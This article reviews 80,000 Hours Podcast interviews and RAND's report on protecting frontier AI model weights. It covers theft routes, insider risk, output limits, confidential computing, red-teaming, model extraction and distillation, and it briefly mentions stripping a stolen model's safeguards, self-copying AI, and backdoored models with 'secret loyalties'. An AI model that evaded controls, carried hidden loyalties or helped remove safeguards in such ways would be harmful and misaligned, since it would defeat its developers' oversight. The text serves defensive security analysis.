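# AI security and model-weight protection on the 80,000 Hours Podcast

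## Model weights and the 2022 interview with Nova DasSarma

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on large global problems. It also runs The 80,000 Hours Podcast, a series of long interviews hosted by Rob Wiblin and Luisa Rodriguez. Two episodes deal mainly with how to protect advanced AI models from theft. Wiblin interviewed Nova DasSarma of the AI company Anthropic in 2022, and Rodriguez interviewed Sella Nevo of RAND, an American research institute, in 2024.

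Thieves would want a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's answers are good, and for a leading model it takes a very large number of specialised chips. In its notes to the 2022 episode, 80,000 Hours put the cost of that training at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model without paying for the training. They can also retrain it, for instance to remove the refusals its makers put in.

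The same notes describe a file of a few gigabytes that runs on an ordinary laptop. That size was too low for the largest models even then. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 350 gigabytes, and running the model takes a server. Still, the weights are unusually valuable for their size, since 350 gigabytes fits on a pocket drive.

Several computer security terms come up throughout. Exfiltration means copying data out of an organisation without permission. The original stays in place, so the owner may never notice. A zero-day is a software flaw that an attacker knows about before the maker has found or fixed it, so no update protects against it. An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, steals or leaks what they can reach.

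### Why protect the weights, and from whom

DasSarma was Anthropic's lead systems architect, in charge of its security and its computing clusters. She had also co-founded Hofvarpnir Studios, a nonprofit building a cluster for academic AI safety researchers. Wiblin recorded the conversation on 31 March 2022, when Anthropic was a year or two old, and released it that June, some months before ChatGPT came out.

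In the 80,000 Hours transcript, DasSarma gives two reasons for guarding model weights. The first is that a couple of gigabytes that took millions of dollars to produce are an appealing target. The second is dual use: the same research can serve good and harmful ends, so protection matters more as models grow more powerful. The first, commercial reason would justify spending up to roughly what the model is worth to the company, but dual use could justify spending more, because a stolen model would mostly harm people other than the company's shareholders.

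DasSarma also considered the model itself a security problem, because it might reveal passwords or social security numbers from its training data, or write code that somebody then runs. The day before the recording, the software company Salesforce had released a 20-billion-parameter model for writing code. She was unhappy that the industry's standard set-up for testing such models did a poor job of isolating the code they produced. She did not want a new model running arbitrary programs with network access.

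DasSarma sorted potential thieves into three groups: individuals, including motivated insiders; criminals and corporate spies; and states. She put criminals and corporate spies together because both are after money, and gave the example of the group that had just broken into Microsoft and Okta, a company that manages logins for other companies. Wiblin thought a respectable American rival was unlikely to steal the weights, since it could buy access or hire away the staff instead.

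Wiblin suggested that nobody had a reliable way to stop a very well-funded attacker, and DasSarma said that was "kind of right". She gave the example of an attack on Apple's iMessage that needed no action from the victim. The attackers sent a file in an old image-compression format called JBIG2, once common in photocopiers. The format lets a file define its own patterns as it unpacks, and the attackers arranged those patterns to act as logic gates, simple switches that can be combined to perform any computation. This in effect gave them a small computer inside the decompression software, which they used to deliver the attack. The only sure defences DasSarma could name were keeping anything valuable off phones or not having phones.

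But she thought far cruder attacks work most often. Someone meets an employee at a party, becomes a friend, gets let into the building and plugs in a USB stick. People with the most access tend to be the hardest to fool, so an attacker may do better targeting somebody in operations, or the security guard whose phone is on the office wifi.

### The Nvidia hack

Wiblin asked whether anyone had ever stolen a machine-learning model. DasSarma could not think of a case (Llama and Miqu had not yet leaked), but said a victim might keep it quiet. The closest case was the theft of data from the chip designer Nvidia in February 2022. Wiblin said the thieves took only gigabytes of data, but that it had perhaps cost billions of dollars to produce.

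DasSarma was fairly relaxed about the theft. Some of Nvidia's designs depend on knowledge that only a few of its engineers have, and she thought spreading it was probably bad for safety. But a competitor could already dissolve the casing of an Nvidia A100 chip in hydrofluoric acid and study the circuits under a microscope, and she was nearly certain that some had. Manufacturing the chips is the hard part, followed by writing the software. AMD made a comparable chip, but machine-learning researchers used it less because it lacked supporting software. By the time a thief had built anything from the files, Nvidia would have moved on to newer designs. Wiblin, who owned Nvidia shares, had checked the price after the announcement and found it had not changed.

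Very little of this reassurance applies to model weights. A stolen chip design still has to be manufactured, which takes a factory and years of work, whereas stolen weights are ready to use once the thief has enough chips to run them. Getting those chips is a real obstacle for an individual but a small one for a state. Only her point about ageing still applies, since a stolen model falls behind as its makers train better ones. That limits the commercial loss but does little to address the dual-use concern, because a dangerous capability stays dangerous after newer models surpass it.

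DasSarma thought that Nvidia, given its size, probably couldn't have prevented the theft, and that it might have happened before without anyone noticing. She recommended that organisations assume a bad actor will get whatever they build, more as a habit of mind than a prediction, because it makes them think harder about what to build.

### Defences and their price

DasSarma quoted a joke from the security industry that the most secure system is one you never turn on. Every defence she described makes work harder for staff in some way, and the more attackers a company tries to stop, the harder it becomes for staff to share work and try things quickly.

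The simplest measure is to let fewer people reach the weights directly, though researchers then have to ask a colleague for things they could once open themselves. DasSarma extended the idea to the whole company, which she said should stay small, check backgrounds and hire people who share its aims. The next measure is software that raises an alert on unusual access, such as someone opening files from Omaha when all the staff are in San Francisco. These alerts leave honest staff alone most of the time, but somebody has to review them, and an employee visiting family in Omaha would trigger the same alert as a thief.

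Wiblin cited the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, as an example of a network that nobody seemed to have penetrated, and DasSarma credited the people it employs to inspect incoming and outgoing traffic. The agency's record is worse than either of them acknowledged. Edward Snowden, a contractor, copied many of its documents in 2013, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools in 2016 and 2017. Snowden is a very clear case of insider threat, at an organisation with more money and guards than any AI company had in 2022.

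DasSarma recommended encrypted cold storage for weights that nobody is using. A company saves many intermediate copies of a model during training and often leaves them on an online system. It could instead encrypt them, move them to an archive where retrieval takes several hours, and set an alarm for any retrieval attempt. The delay makes this method unsuitable for a model that customers are using, because its weights have to be on running servers.

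She also wanted employees to work only on devices that the company owns and controls. Everyone would use the same kind of laptop, with an encrypted disk and limits on which programs and websites it can open. If an employee opens a booby-trapped document while shopping online at home, the attacker gets into a personal computer but still has to get from there into a work one. Employees give up some freedom and convenience in exchange.

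The last of her main measures replaces the trusted office network. On a traditional network, a computer that has joined can open shared files without further checks, which is why the guard's phone matters. Google's BeyondCorp system instead checks the user's identity at every step. To keep people from having to type passwords all day, she paired this approach with single sign-on, where one login covers many services, and with physical security keys. The newer keys produce a response that works only for the site the user is actually on, so a fake login page collects nothing useful. Anthropic had an advantage because it started during the pandemic with people at home and never had an office network to trust.

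American military software is often written under much stricter conditions, in a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a building that blocks radio signals and has armed guards outside. Developers cannot bring devices in or take code home. They need their own copies of all the documentation and software libraries that others fetch from the internet, and any of those copies may contain a flaw. Even isolation can fail against a state. DasSarma's favourite hack was Stuxnet, a virus that reached uranium centrifuges on a network with no outside connection and made them break themselves. A SCIF also cannot serve a model to the public. Her compromise was to keep most of the system inside a protected zone and pass everything through one small gatekeeper program, ideally one mathematically proven to have no bugs.

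The podcast's team reused the part of her account about well-funded adversaries in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025).

### Whether to train such models at all

Wiblin concluded that if nobody can keep such a file from a serious attacker, perhaps nobody should train models whose leak would be a disaster. DasSarma partly agreed, though she worked at an AI company. She said the difficulty of securing models was one reason not to train them. But people are tempted to build capable models anyway, so she thought it was important to develop tools for defending them. A defender who notices an attack in progress has a better chance of keeping the model contained for longer.

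This is a good argument for security work but a much weaker one for training the model. If other people will build dangerous models, that is a reason to have good security measures available, but it doesn't follow that Anthropic should train another model worth stealing.

She later supplied something like the missing step, when Wiblin raised the worry that safety-minded companies speed up the whole field. She thought an American ban would not stop the research but would drive out the safety researchers and leave the work to people interested only in capabilities. She guessed that keeping capable models within a few organisations that had pledged to act responsibly lowered the odds of a catastrophe. That step depends heavily on security, because anyone who copies a careful company's weights gets the capability without having to be careful. The more likely theft is, the weaker the case for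 having careful companies build capable models first.

DasSarma thought theft was likely. "If we were to produce AGI in our kitchen, it would be stolen," she said, referring to artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn and do a very wide range of things. She hoped companies would have more time, enough to build formally verified systems that resist such attacks.

### Formal verification four years on

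Formal verification means writing a mathematical proof that a program behaves as its specification requires. Ordinary testing tries only some inputs, while a proof covers every input that meets its assumptions. DasSarma used the programming language C, in which much basic software is written, to explain why this matters for security. C leaves the effect of certain operations undefined, and a strange enough input can make a program crash or overwrite memory it should not touch. Proving that no such input exists is hard because the possible combinations multiply, so verifiers split a program into parts, prove each one and then prove how the parts interact. In 2022 the successes were mostly academic, such as microkernels, which are very small operating-system cores with limited functions.

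She expected that wide use would require "some really significant advances in programming language theory". Answering a different question, she said that machine learning might drive formal verification forward, a remark that later developments have supported far more than the first.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem. Smith (2026) notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that formal verification had long been too expensive for almost everyone. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) reported in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that in November Google DeepMind's agents proved the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the level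 of machine instructions.

The price of labour changed. Kleppmann (2025) had explained the mechanism almost a year earlier in *Prediction*. Language models make things up, which is a serious fault in most work but nearly harmless in writing proofs, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again, without anyone having to read the proof.

The Anthropic project also did not need much of the theory that DasSarma thought the field was waiting for. It proved facts about compiled code, the machine instructions a chip runs, rather than the source code programmers write. Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that this removes the need to build a separate mathematical model of each programming language or to trust its compiler.

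The proofs are narrower than the headline number suggests. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 entry points into the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V chip. Under those conditions, the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Most servers and phones use other kinds of chip, for which a compiler produces different instructions. The Signal result is similarly limited to a test program for one-to-one messaging and leaves out the rest of Signal's library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

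Keles thinks AI has already made formal verification mainstream, and would like people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead name the property proved and the assumptions behind it. Writing for a company that sells verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications, which must correctly state what the program should do.

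So DasSarma was too pessimistic about what verifying software would take, though ordinary software teams probably still don't do it routinely. Verification helps protect model weights, but only partly. A proof that a program won't crash is useful for software that unpacks files from strangers, like the decompressor in the iMessage attack, but it doesn't protect against the friend from the party with the USB stick.

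### Whether machine learning favours attackers or defenders

Wiblin described a fear, already common in 2022, that AI would become so good at finding flaws that anyone with the model could break into any system. The usual answer is that defenders have the model too, and can find and fix the flaws first. DasSarma called it a hard question but was hopeful overall, though she expected "growing pains". She said that Apple and others already used machine learning in their security work, that researchers would get better tools, and that models could inspect network traffic for signs of theft.

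Defenders have used AI to find many software flaws this year. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious and previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. A few months later, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than a thousand open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Anthropic and six outside security firms had by then checked 1,752 of the serious ones. About 91% were genuine, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

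Fixing the flaws has gone much more slowly. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew of 629 that had been fixed, about one in eight. Anthropic may have missed some fixes, and some disclosures were presumably recent. Even so, Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* that the company itself saw checking, disclosing and patching as the new bottleneck.

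DasSarma had described this weakness in 2022 without connecting it to AI. She said that failure to install security updates was extremely common, because an update means taking a system down and may break something else. She had once spent months at an American biotechnology institute on an operating-system upgrade that broke the way its computers looked up users, and she had not solved the problem when she left. She proposed copying the Linux kernel's maintainers, who add security fixes to several older versions so that users can stay safe without accepting other changes. That takes people and money, which many volunteer projects lack.

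Attackers use the same tools. SC Media recounts Anthropic's 2025 report that suspected China-sponsored hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, in a campaign against about 30 organisations. The announcement of the 123-library proofs opens with the statement that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, and that the standard defences no longer suffice. That assessment, from inside Anthropic, where DasSarma used to work, is much gloomier than what she said in 2022.

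It is therefore still unclear whether her forecast will prove right. The tools she hoped for exist and work, but an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw and can use it the same day. While repair lags this far behind discovery, attackers probably have the advantage. The public numbers may also make defence look more successful than it is, because most come from a company that sells the models and because successful intruders, unlike defenders, don't publish their counts. DasSarma made the same point about fake social-media profiles, saying that nobody detects the ones that work.

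## The 2024 interview with Sella Nevo on the RAND report

Nova DasSarma had sorted thieves into three groups and doubted that anyone could reliably stop the strongest. Two years later, Sella Nevo described the same problem on the podcast in far more detail. He directed RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological risks and new technologies, and was the lead author of *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024) published that May with help from the security company Pattern Labs. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) gives the transcript of the interview, which came out in August. Frontier models are those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time.

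The RAND team interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and national security officials. The team used these interviews and several hundred written sources to compile 38 ways to steal a model's weights and 167 measures against them. Nevo didn't expect any company to adopt all 167 as written. He called them a benchmark, meaning a company needs comparable protection to hold off a given attacker.

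Rodriguez counted seven top priorities: keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, give fewer people access to them, harden the software staff use to work with them, run a programme against insider threats, use several layers of defence, hire outsiders to attempt a break-in, and adopt a chip technology called confidential computing. RAND's summary lists another priority before these seven, a security plan focused on theft of the weights. RAND thought companies could do most of this within about a year but had not yet done it thoroughly.

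### Why the weights come first

Rodriguez would have guessed that a company's code or its best algorithms mattered more than the weights. Nevo answered that the weights combine everything expensive about a model. He cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which exclude much of the cost of talent and infrastructure. A thief avoids these costs and can run the model for less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Because the model runs on other machines, the thief also escapes the company's monitoring and can train away the model's safeguards.

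Weights are also easier to guard than ideas. RAND points out that most staff can use a model without reading its weights, whereas many engineers need to know its design and can leak it from memory. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a follow-up that Nevo co-wrote, identifies 44 ways for such know-how to leak, including casual conversation. It also cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. So Rodriguez's guess was reasonable, because stolen know-how also helps a thief build later models, while stolen weights provide only one model, which becomes outdated.

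She asked whether newer models would soon make a stolen one worthless. Nevo said it depends on what the thief wants. In economic competition between countries, a model's age matters, though a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where they would otherwise have been. He worried more about misuse, where a dangerous model stays dangerous however old it is.

I think this reply is strongest for biological weapons, Nevo's main example, and weaker for hacking, where a model's knowledge of software flaws loses value as people fix them. It also assumes that nobody can get a similar model legally. RAND acknowledges this by listing the availability of comparable capabilities among the things to consider before deciding how much protection a model needs.

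### Five classes of attacker

Because no system is perfectly secure, Nevo preferred to ask whom a system is secure against rather than whether it is secure. The RAND report therefore defines five classes of attacker by operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). The staffing and budget figures below are rough ones Nevo gave in the interview.

| Attacker class | Staff and budget for one operation | Matching level | Examples of what the level requires |
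|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | Standard security products, encrypted weights |
| OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person for several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | Weights only on servers, outside testing |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Dozens of people and up to $1 million for a syndicate; an insider may have less but starts with access | SL3 | No direct reading of weights, two independent layers of defence |
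| OC4: routine operations by leading state agencies | Hundreds of people, up to $10 million | SL4 | Limits on output built into the hardware, four layers |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | Perhaps thousands of people and $1 billion | SL5 | Weights on an isolated network or in special tamper-proof hardware, eight layers |

Insiders and crime syndicates have little in common, but defending against them takes similar effort and many of the same measures. In both cases the company must assume the attacker is already past the outer defences.

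Defences need more layers because of zero-days, which are unknown flaws that attackers can exploit. Three layers may well stop an attacker with one or two zero-days, but they are not much of an obstacle to a state, which may have fifty or a hundred. The biggest dollar increase in the table is between the top two classes, from $10 million for OC4 to $1 billion for OC5. Nevo said the most capable states can run about a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a few at OC5.

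### SolarWinds, Llama and Miqu

RAND sorts the 38 routes to the weights into nine categories. Many are ordinary hacking, through flawed software, stolen logins or careless configuration. Others go through suppliers, physical access to buildings, or employees who have been bribed, threatened or misled. A few are specific to AI, and two of those require only the model's answers. Nevo called the software used for machine learning "shockingly insecure" and blamed this partly on the industry's rush to market.

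His main example of a state operation was the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019. Hackers thought to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service got into SolarWinds, a company whose products manage other organisations' networks. They tampered with the system that builds its software, so developers saw clean code while customers received a version with a backdoor. About 18,000 organisations installed it as a routine update. The hackers then chose more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and targeted each one manually. The hack went unnoticed for about 14 months.

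An AI company with excellent security could still lose its weights through a supplier, so Nevo advised holding suppliers to the same standard as the company itself. He thought each particular attack was preventable, but that the number of different attacks made defense difficult.

Nevo knew of two AI models that had already leaked, but he learned little about security from either case. Meta's Llama leaked in 2023, when Meta was giving it to almost anyone who asked and planned to release it openly anyway. Miqu, a model from the French company Mistral, leaked in 2024 when an employee of one of Mistral's customers uploaded it. Mistral's chief executive jokingly suggested that the uploader credit the company.

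Nevo is right that neither leak tested a serious defence. RAND nevertheless opens its case by saying that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had irreversibly leaked. This makes the leaks sound more relevant than Nevo did in the interview. In his view, Llama did show that people with the weights can easily undo safeguards added at the end of training.

### Fifty trusted employees

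Nevo said that hundreds of people could reach the weights even at the companies that took security most seriously. He tried to show why that was too many. Suppose a chief executive has 50 employees with full access and is 98% sure of each. The chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times:

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

If a company gives 50 people access and is 98% sure that each is trustworthy, there is about a 64% chance of a leak. With five such people the chance is 9.6%, and with six it is 11.4%, so a company that wants to keep the risk under 10% can give access to only five. To give 50 people access at the same risk, it would have to be about 99.8% sure of each.

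The multiplication assumes that employees act independently, and they probably don't. The chance of a leak would be only 2% if they were so alike that either all of them or none would leak, and a leak would be certain if each would leak only in circumstances where the others wouldn't. Colleagues share a workplace and often a set of beliefs, so they tend to hate the same company decisions. That makes leaks cluster, which lowers the chance of at least one below 64%. Recruitment by spies may add to the clustering. By Nevo's account, a good spy tells employees a story that fits what they already believe, for instance that AI should belong to everyone. The same story may work on several of them.

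The 98% figure for each person's reliability is also a guess, and it doesn't specify a time period. With 200 people, the formula gives a 98% chance of a leak, yet the only leaks Nevo could name were of two lightly guarded models. Perhaps some thefts went unnoticed, or staff are more reliable than he supposed. I would accept that every extra person adds risk, but not rely on the 64% estimate.

RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to model weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought a reduction that large was unnecessary or unworkable. For SL3, RAND settled on letting at most 20 people copy the weights, with several people approving each copy.

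### A hundred bits a second

Researchers need to work with the weights, so Nevo wanted to limit what people with access can do. A company can let most staff use only programs that its security team has checked. The few who need to read weights freely can do so in a sealed room that no data leaves. As a middle option, researchers can run any code on a secure server that returns very little output.

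Nevo suggested a limit of 100 bits a second, on the grounds that people can't take in more than that anyway. The limit covers all output, because a thief could disguise weights as something else. Take a model of 10 trillion bits, a size he used elsewhere in the interview:

10,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 100 bits per second = 100,000,000,000 seconds ≈ 3,200 years

That assumes one channel running without a break. A thief may not need all the bits, though. Nevo noted that models often work reasonably well with 4 bits per weight instead of 16. Many are also a "mixture of experts", which he described as perhaps eight separate models that share the work, so one might be enough for some purposes. This description favors the thief, since the experts in most such models are parts of a network and don't work alone. Together, these two reductions cut the target to one thirty-second, or about 310 billion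 bits, which would take roughly 100 years to transmit.

RAND's example is looser and would allow each approved researcher a gigabyte of output a month, an average of about 3,000 bits a second. At that rate, one insider could steal the reduced target in a little over three years, and ten working together could do it in about four months. RAND also suggests keeping total output below 1% of the weights per year, but for a model this size, one researcher's quota would use nearly all of that. The method works only if the quotas are much tighter than RAND's example or the model is much larger.

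The experts also disagreed about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate research. Nevo admitted that the limits need better tools. For example, a researcher who wants a chart should receive the few numbers behind it and plot them on another computer.

### Confidential computing

Encryption usually protects data while it is stored or travelling. To use the data, a computer has to decrypt it, and an attacker inside the system can wait for that moment. Confidential computing closes this gap in four steps:

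1. The company stores the weights only in encrypted form.
2. A protected part of the chip holds the key, and the key never leaves it.
3. That part refuses to run any code except a program the company has checked and signed.
4. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected part, computes an answer and sends out only the answer.

If everything works, even an administrator with full control of the server never sees the weights. Nevo was surprised by how uniformly the experts liked the idea, since they disagreed on so much else. The RAND report includes it at SL4 and above.

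He warned against treating it as a complete solution. It does not stop people from misusing the model through its normal interface or learning from its answers. It also fails if somebody tampers with the chip before delivery, or if the people who sign the code are dishonest. Without extra measures, an attacker may still infer secrets from side channels such as the chip's power use or timing.

In mid-2024, Nvidia's H100 was the only AI chip that supported confidential computing, and Nvidia did not claim that it could withstand physical attack. RAND requires such resistance at SL4, so no AI chip then on sale met that standard. Nvidia has since added confidential computing to its newer Blackwell chips. In October 2025, academic researchers announced a physical attack called TEE.fail, in which a cheap device attached to a server's memory extracted secret keys from protected processors. An attacker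 with those keys could also defeat the checks meant to show that an Nvidia chip is running in protected mode.

### What a failed break-in shows

Nobody can prove from first principles that a whole company is secure. Nevo therefore wanted companies to pay talented people to try to steal the weights, a practice called red-teaming. (AI companies also use the word for testing what a model will say or do, which is a different exercise.)

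A red team that gets in has found a real weakness, but one that fails may only have been weak or short of time. Most of Nevo's conditions are ways to make failure informative. The team needs skills beyond hacking, because real attackers also enter buildings and deceive staff. The company's defenders shouldn't know when the team is coming, and the team's pay should depend on succeeding without being caught. If the company wants to reassure a government or the public, the team has to come from outside the company.

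No company can hire a red team as large as a state's team of attackers, so Nevo proposed giving the red team advantages instead. It might start with an employee's login and a full description of the defences, plus a few cards that each let it declare one obstacle beaten, as if it had a zero-day. The company grants these privileges to imitate an attacker that has them, so it can't dismiss a successful break-in by saying that a real attacker would have lacked them. For SL3 and above, the RAND report goes further by having the red team test each layer of defence separately and failing the whole system if any one layer fails.

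### Whether anyone can stop a state

The experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals, whose attacks companies see all the time, but they disagreed almost completely about states. Some told Nevo that ordinary good practice would stop even the best state operation, while others said that nothing physically possible would stop one. Nevo thought known break-ins had refuted the optimists. He thought the pessimists exaggerated slightly, since states have failed to get some secrets they badly wanted.

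RAND's position is closer to the pessimists'. It judged in 2024 that nobody could protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers, and that developing the missing defences might take about five years. The experts who knew most about state attacks said that the vast majority never become public, so a count of known cases understates what states can do. But this secrecy also makes the experts' claims very hard to check. The requirements for SL4 and SL5 are informed guesses, and a company that met all of them still couldn't be sure it had stopped a state.

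### Working out the weights from the answers

Model extraction means inferring a model's weights from its answers. The experts' views of its difficulty ranged from trivial to mathematically impossible. The best argument for impossibility comes from information theory. If the weights hold 10 trillion bits, nobody can recover them from a billion bits of output.

Nevo accepted the principle but disputed the numbers. A thief who needs only 1/32 of the model has to obtain about 310 billion bits. Nevo estimated that ChatGPT produced at least 100 billion bits of answers a day. Someone who secretly sent a tenth of its queries, through millions of fake accounts, would collect enough in about a month, though he said a couple of months to be cautious. An intruder on the company's network might collect the bits faster and with less monitoring.

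This shows only that the counting argument doesn't rule out extraction. The argument also counts every bit of an answer as new information about the weights. Most bits aren't, because ordinary language is predictable and much of an answer follows from the question, so extraction would probably require many times more output. It would also require a method for turning that information into weights.

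Nevo knew of no method that could recover a whole frontier model, though researchers had recovered one layer of some OpenAI models through the public interface. He compared neural networks to the scrambling functions in early mobile phones. Cryptographers had designed those functions to hide a secret key, which neural networks are not designed to do, yet attackers learned to extract the key, at first with tens of thousands of queries and eventually with eight. Rodriguez pointed out that a model has vastly more to extract than a phone's key, and Nevo agreed that this was a real difference.

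### Distillation and the 2026 advisory

Distillation avoids the problem because it doesn't require access to the weights. The distiller trains a second model on the first one's answers until the two behave similarly, though their weights are different. The distiller never has the original model, and still needs chips and their own model to train. Nevo said developers did this all the time, and that many open models had learned from closed ones. People usually dismissed the danger because the copy is worse than the original. He thought this was broadly reasonable but warned against being too sure of it.

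Events have supported his view, according to a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the American civilian cybersecurity agency) on how Chinese companies use American models. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with their government's knowledge. They say Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. The companies allegedly used resellers that hide their customers' identities, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. These methods get a model's answers in breach of its owner's terms, without stealing its weights.

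Based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, the agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development rather than a supplement. I'm not sure the scale supports that. Nevo mentioned a rumour that GPT-4 trained on more than ten terabytes of data, which would be trillions of tokens, so billions of tokens are a small share of a large model's training data. They could still matter a lot late in training, when developers use smaller sets of carefully chosen examples, and several of the skills on the agencies' lists belong to that stage. The agencies are also careless with dates. They say that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025.

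Most of the defences Nevo recommended don't help against distillation. A distiller can get everything it needs from a model's answers, even if the company keeps the weights in a protected chip and gives only five people access. RAND's more relevant measures are limiting how much each account can ask and searching for suspicious patterns across accounts. Distillers get around the limits by spreading their questions over many accounts and providers, so the agencies want companies to compare records with one another. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. That would give worse answers to any honest customer the company suspects by mistake, and the agencies report that distillers already run quality checks to catch altered answers.

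## How guests debated security rules for AI companies

Nevo described what a company would have to do to protect its model weights. Other guests debated whether anyone should force companies to do this, and what should happen if companies can't.

### From one episode to fifteen guests

Computer security came up on the show before AI theft did. In October 2019 Wiblin interviewed the security writer Bruce Schneier, who thought it was a bad idea to connect everything to the internet. DasSarma followed in June 2022. The subject came up much more often after ChatGPT was released that November. In 2023 Lennart Heim, who studies computing power, discussed AI that might copy itself from machine to machine like a computer worm. Holden Karnofsky argued for security rules that July, and Tantum Collins discussed the politics in October. In April 2024 the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained that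 some AI companies gave hardly any thought to how an attacker would behave. Nevo's interview came out in August, and Nick Joseph of Anthropic appeared three weeks later.

80,000 Hours reissued the DasSarma interview in January 2025 and released its compilation of 15 guests on 28 March. By then, guests were worried about more than outsiders copying model weights. Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind discussed a developer planting a backdoor in its own model to deter thieves. Tom Davidson, whose full episode had not yet been released, warned about "secret loyalties", meaning AI that somebody has trained to serve them covertly.

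Few of the guests who argued about rules were security specialists, and Karnofsky called himself "not an expert at all". Wiblin told him that the show had tried to book security staff from AI companies, but that they were limited in what they could reveal about their work.

### Karnofsky's case for a licence

Karnofsky had co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and was moving to full-time work on AI. 80,000 Hours disclosed two conflicts of interest: his wife was Anthropic's president, and Open Philanthropy was the podcast's largest funder. He joined Anthropic in 2025.

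He had tried to imagine ways the arrival of powerful AI could go well, and found that almost all of them required that no evil person steal the weights. Theft undoes a company's other precautions, so security matters whether someone fears AI that pursues its own goals or people who use AI to build weapons.

If governments required a licence to train frontier models, Karnofsky would attach a security requirement to it. He also floated a much stricter rule, under which governments would treat every AI model as top-secret information and keep it on isolated networks. He called this only "arguably" right.

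A minimum standard would mostly require measures companies already know how to take, but a top-secret standard would end public access, since an isolated network can't serve customers. RAND judged a year later that nobody could protect an internet-connected model from the strongest states, so a licence that required such protection would have amounted to a ban.

Wiblin agreed with Karnofsky but tried to argue the other side. Even if the greatest security effort in history raised the cost of stealing a model to a billion dollars, he said, that would still be "peanuts" to China, and the effort might only give everyone false comfort. He suggested that perhaps the right message was not to train such models, or to move the training inside the National Security Agency's building.

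Karnofsky did not see how either alternative would work. He argued that not training would work only if everyone in the world agreed to it forever, and that if the NSA can be secure, a company can probably learn to do what the NSA does. He also doubted that better security would make anyone complacent, because a large security staff would be the first to warn that a model was not safe.

He also disputed the point about the billion dollars, arguing that very hard operations often fail and that a few failures might take months, during which the model's owner builds a better one. A state also has to consider the risk of getting caught. Karnofsky imagined a future system of standards and monitoring that would look for stolen models and punish whoever took them, with penalties as large as necessary.

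Nevo's later estimate that even the most capable states can mount only a few billion-dollar operations a year partly supports him. If stealing a model cost that much, a state would have to weigh the theft against its other top priorities. It might well still choose to steal a frontier model, but it would probably steal fewer models overall.

The argument from delay works for a race between countries but poorly for misuse, because Nevo said a model's age matters much less there. The argument from punishment works only if someone notices the theft, which can take a long time, as the SolarWinds hack showed.

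There is also little reason to think that stealing model weights costs anything like a billion dollars today. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) describes an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI. Gladstone thought Chinese intelligence probably already had access to model weights, and it described attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. Those attacks are sabotage rather than theft, but they suggest that the companies were far from Wiblin's hypothetical.

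### Whether security unites rival camps

Some people who worry about AI fear human extinction, others care mainly about national security, and others about harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. Wiblin suggested to Collins, who had worked on AI policy at DeepMind and the White House, that strict security for frontier models could unite these groups. Neither national security officials nor people worried about extinction want dangerous technology to reach terrorists or rival states. Wiblin guessed that nearly everyone else would be at worst neutral.

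"I think that's totally right, actually," Collins said. He then moved on to uses of AI that almost nobody opposes, such as finding cures for dangerous diseases, so neither of them tested the idea.

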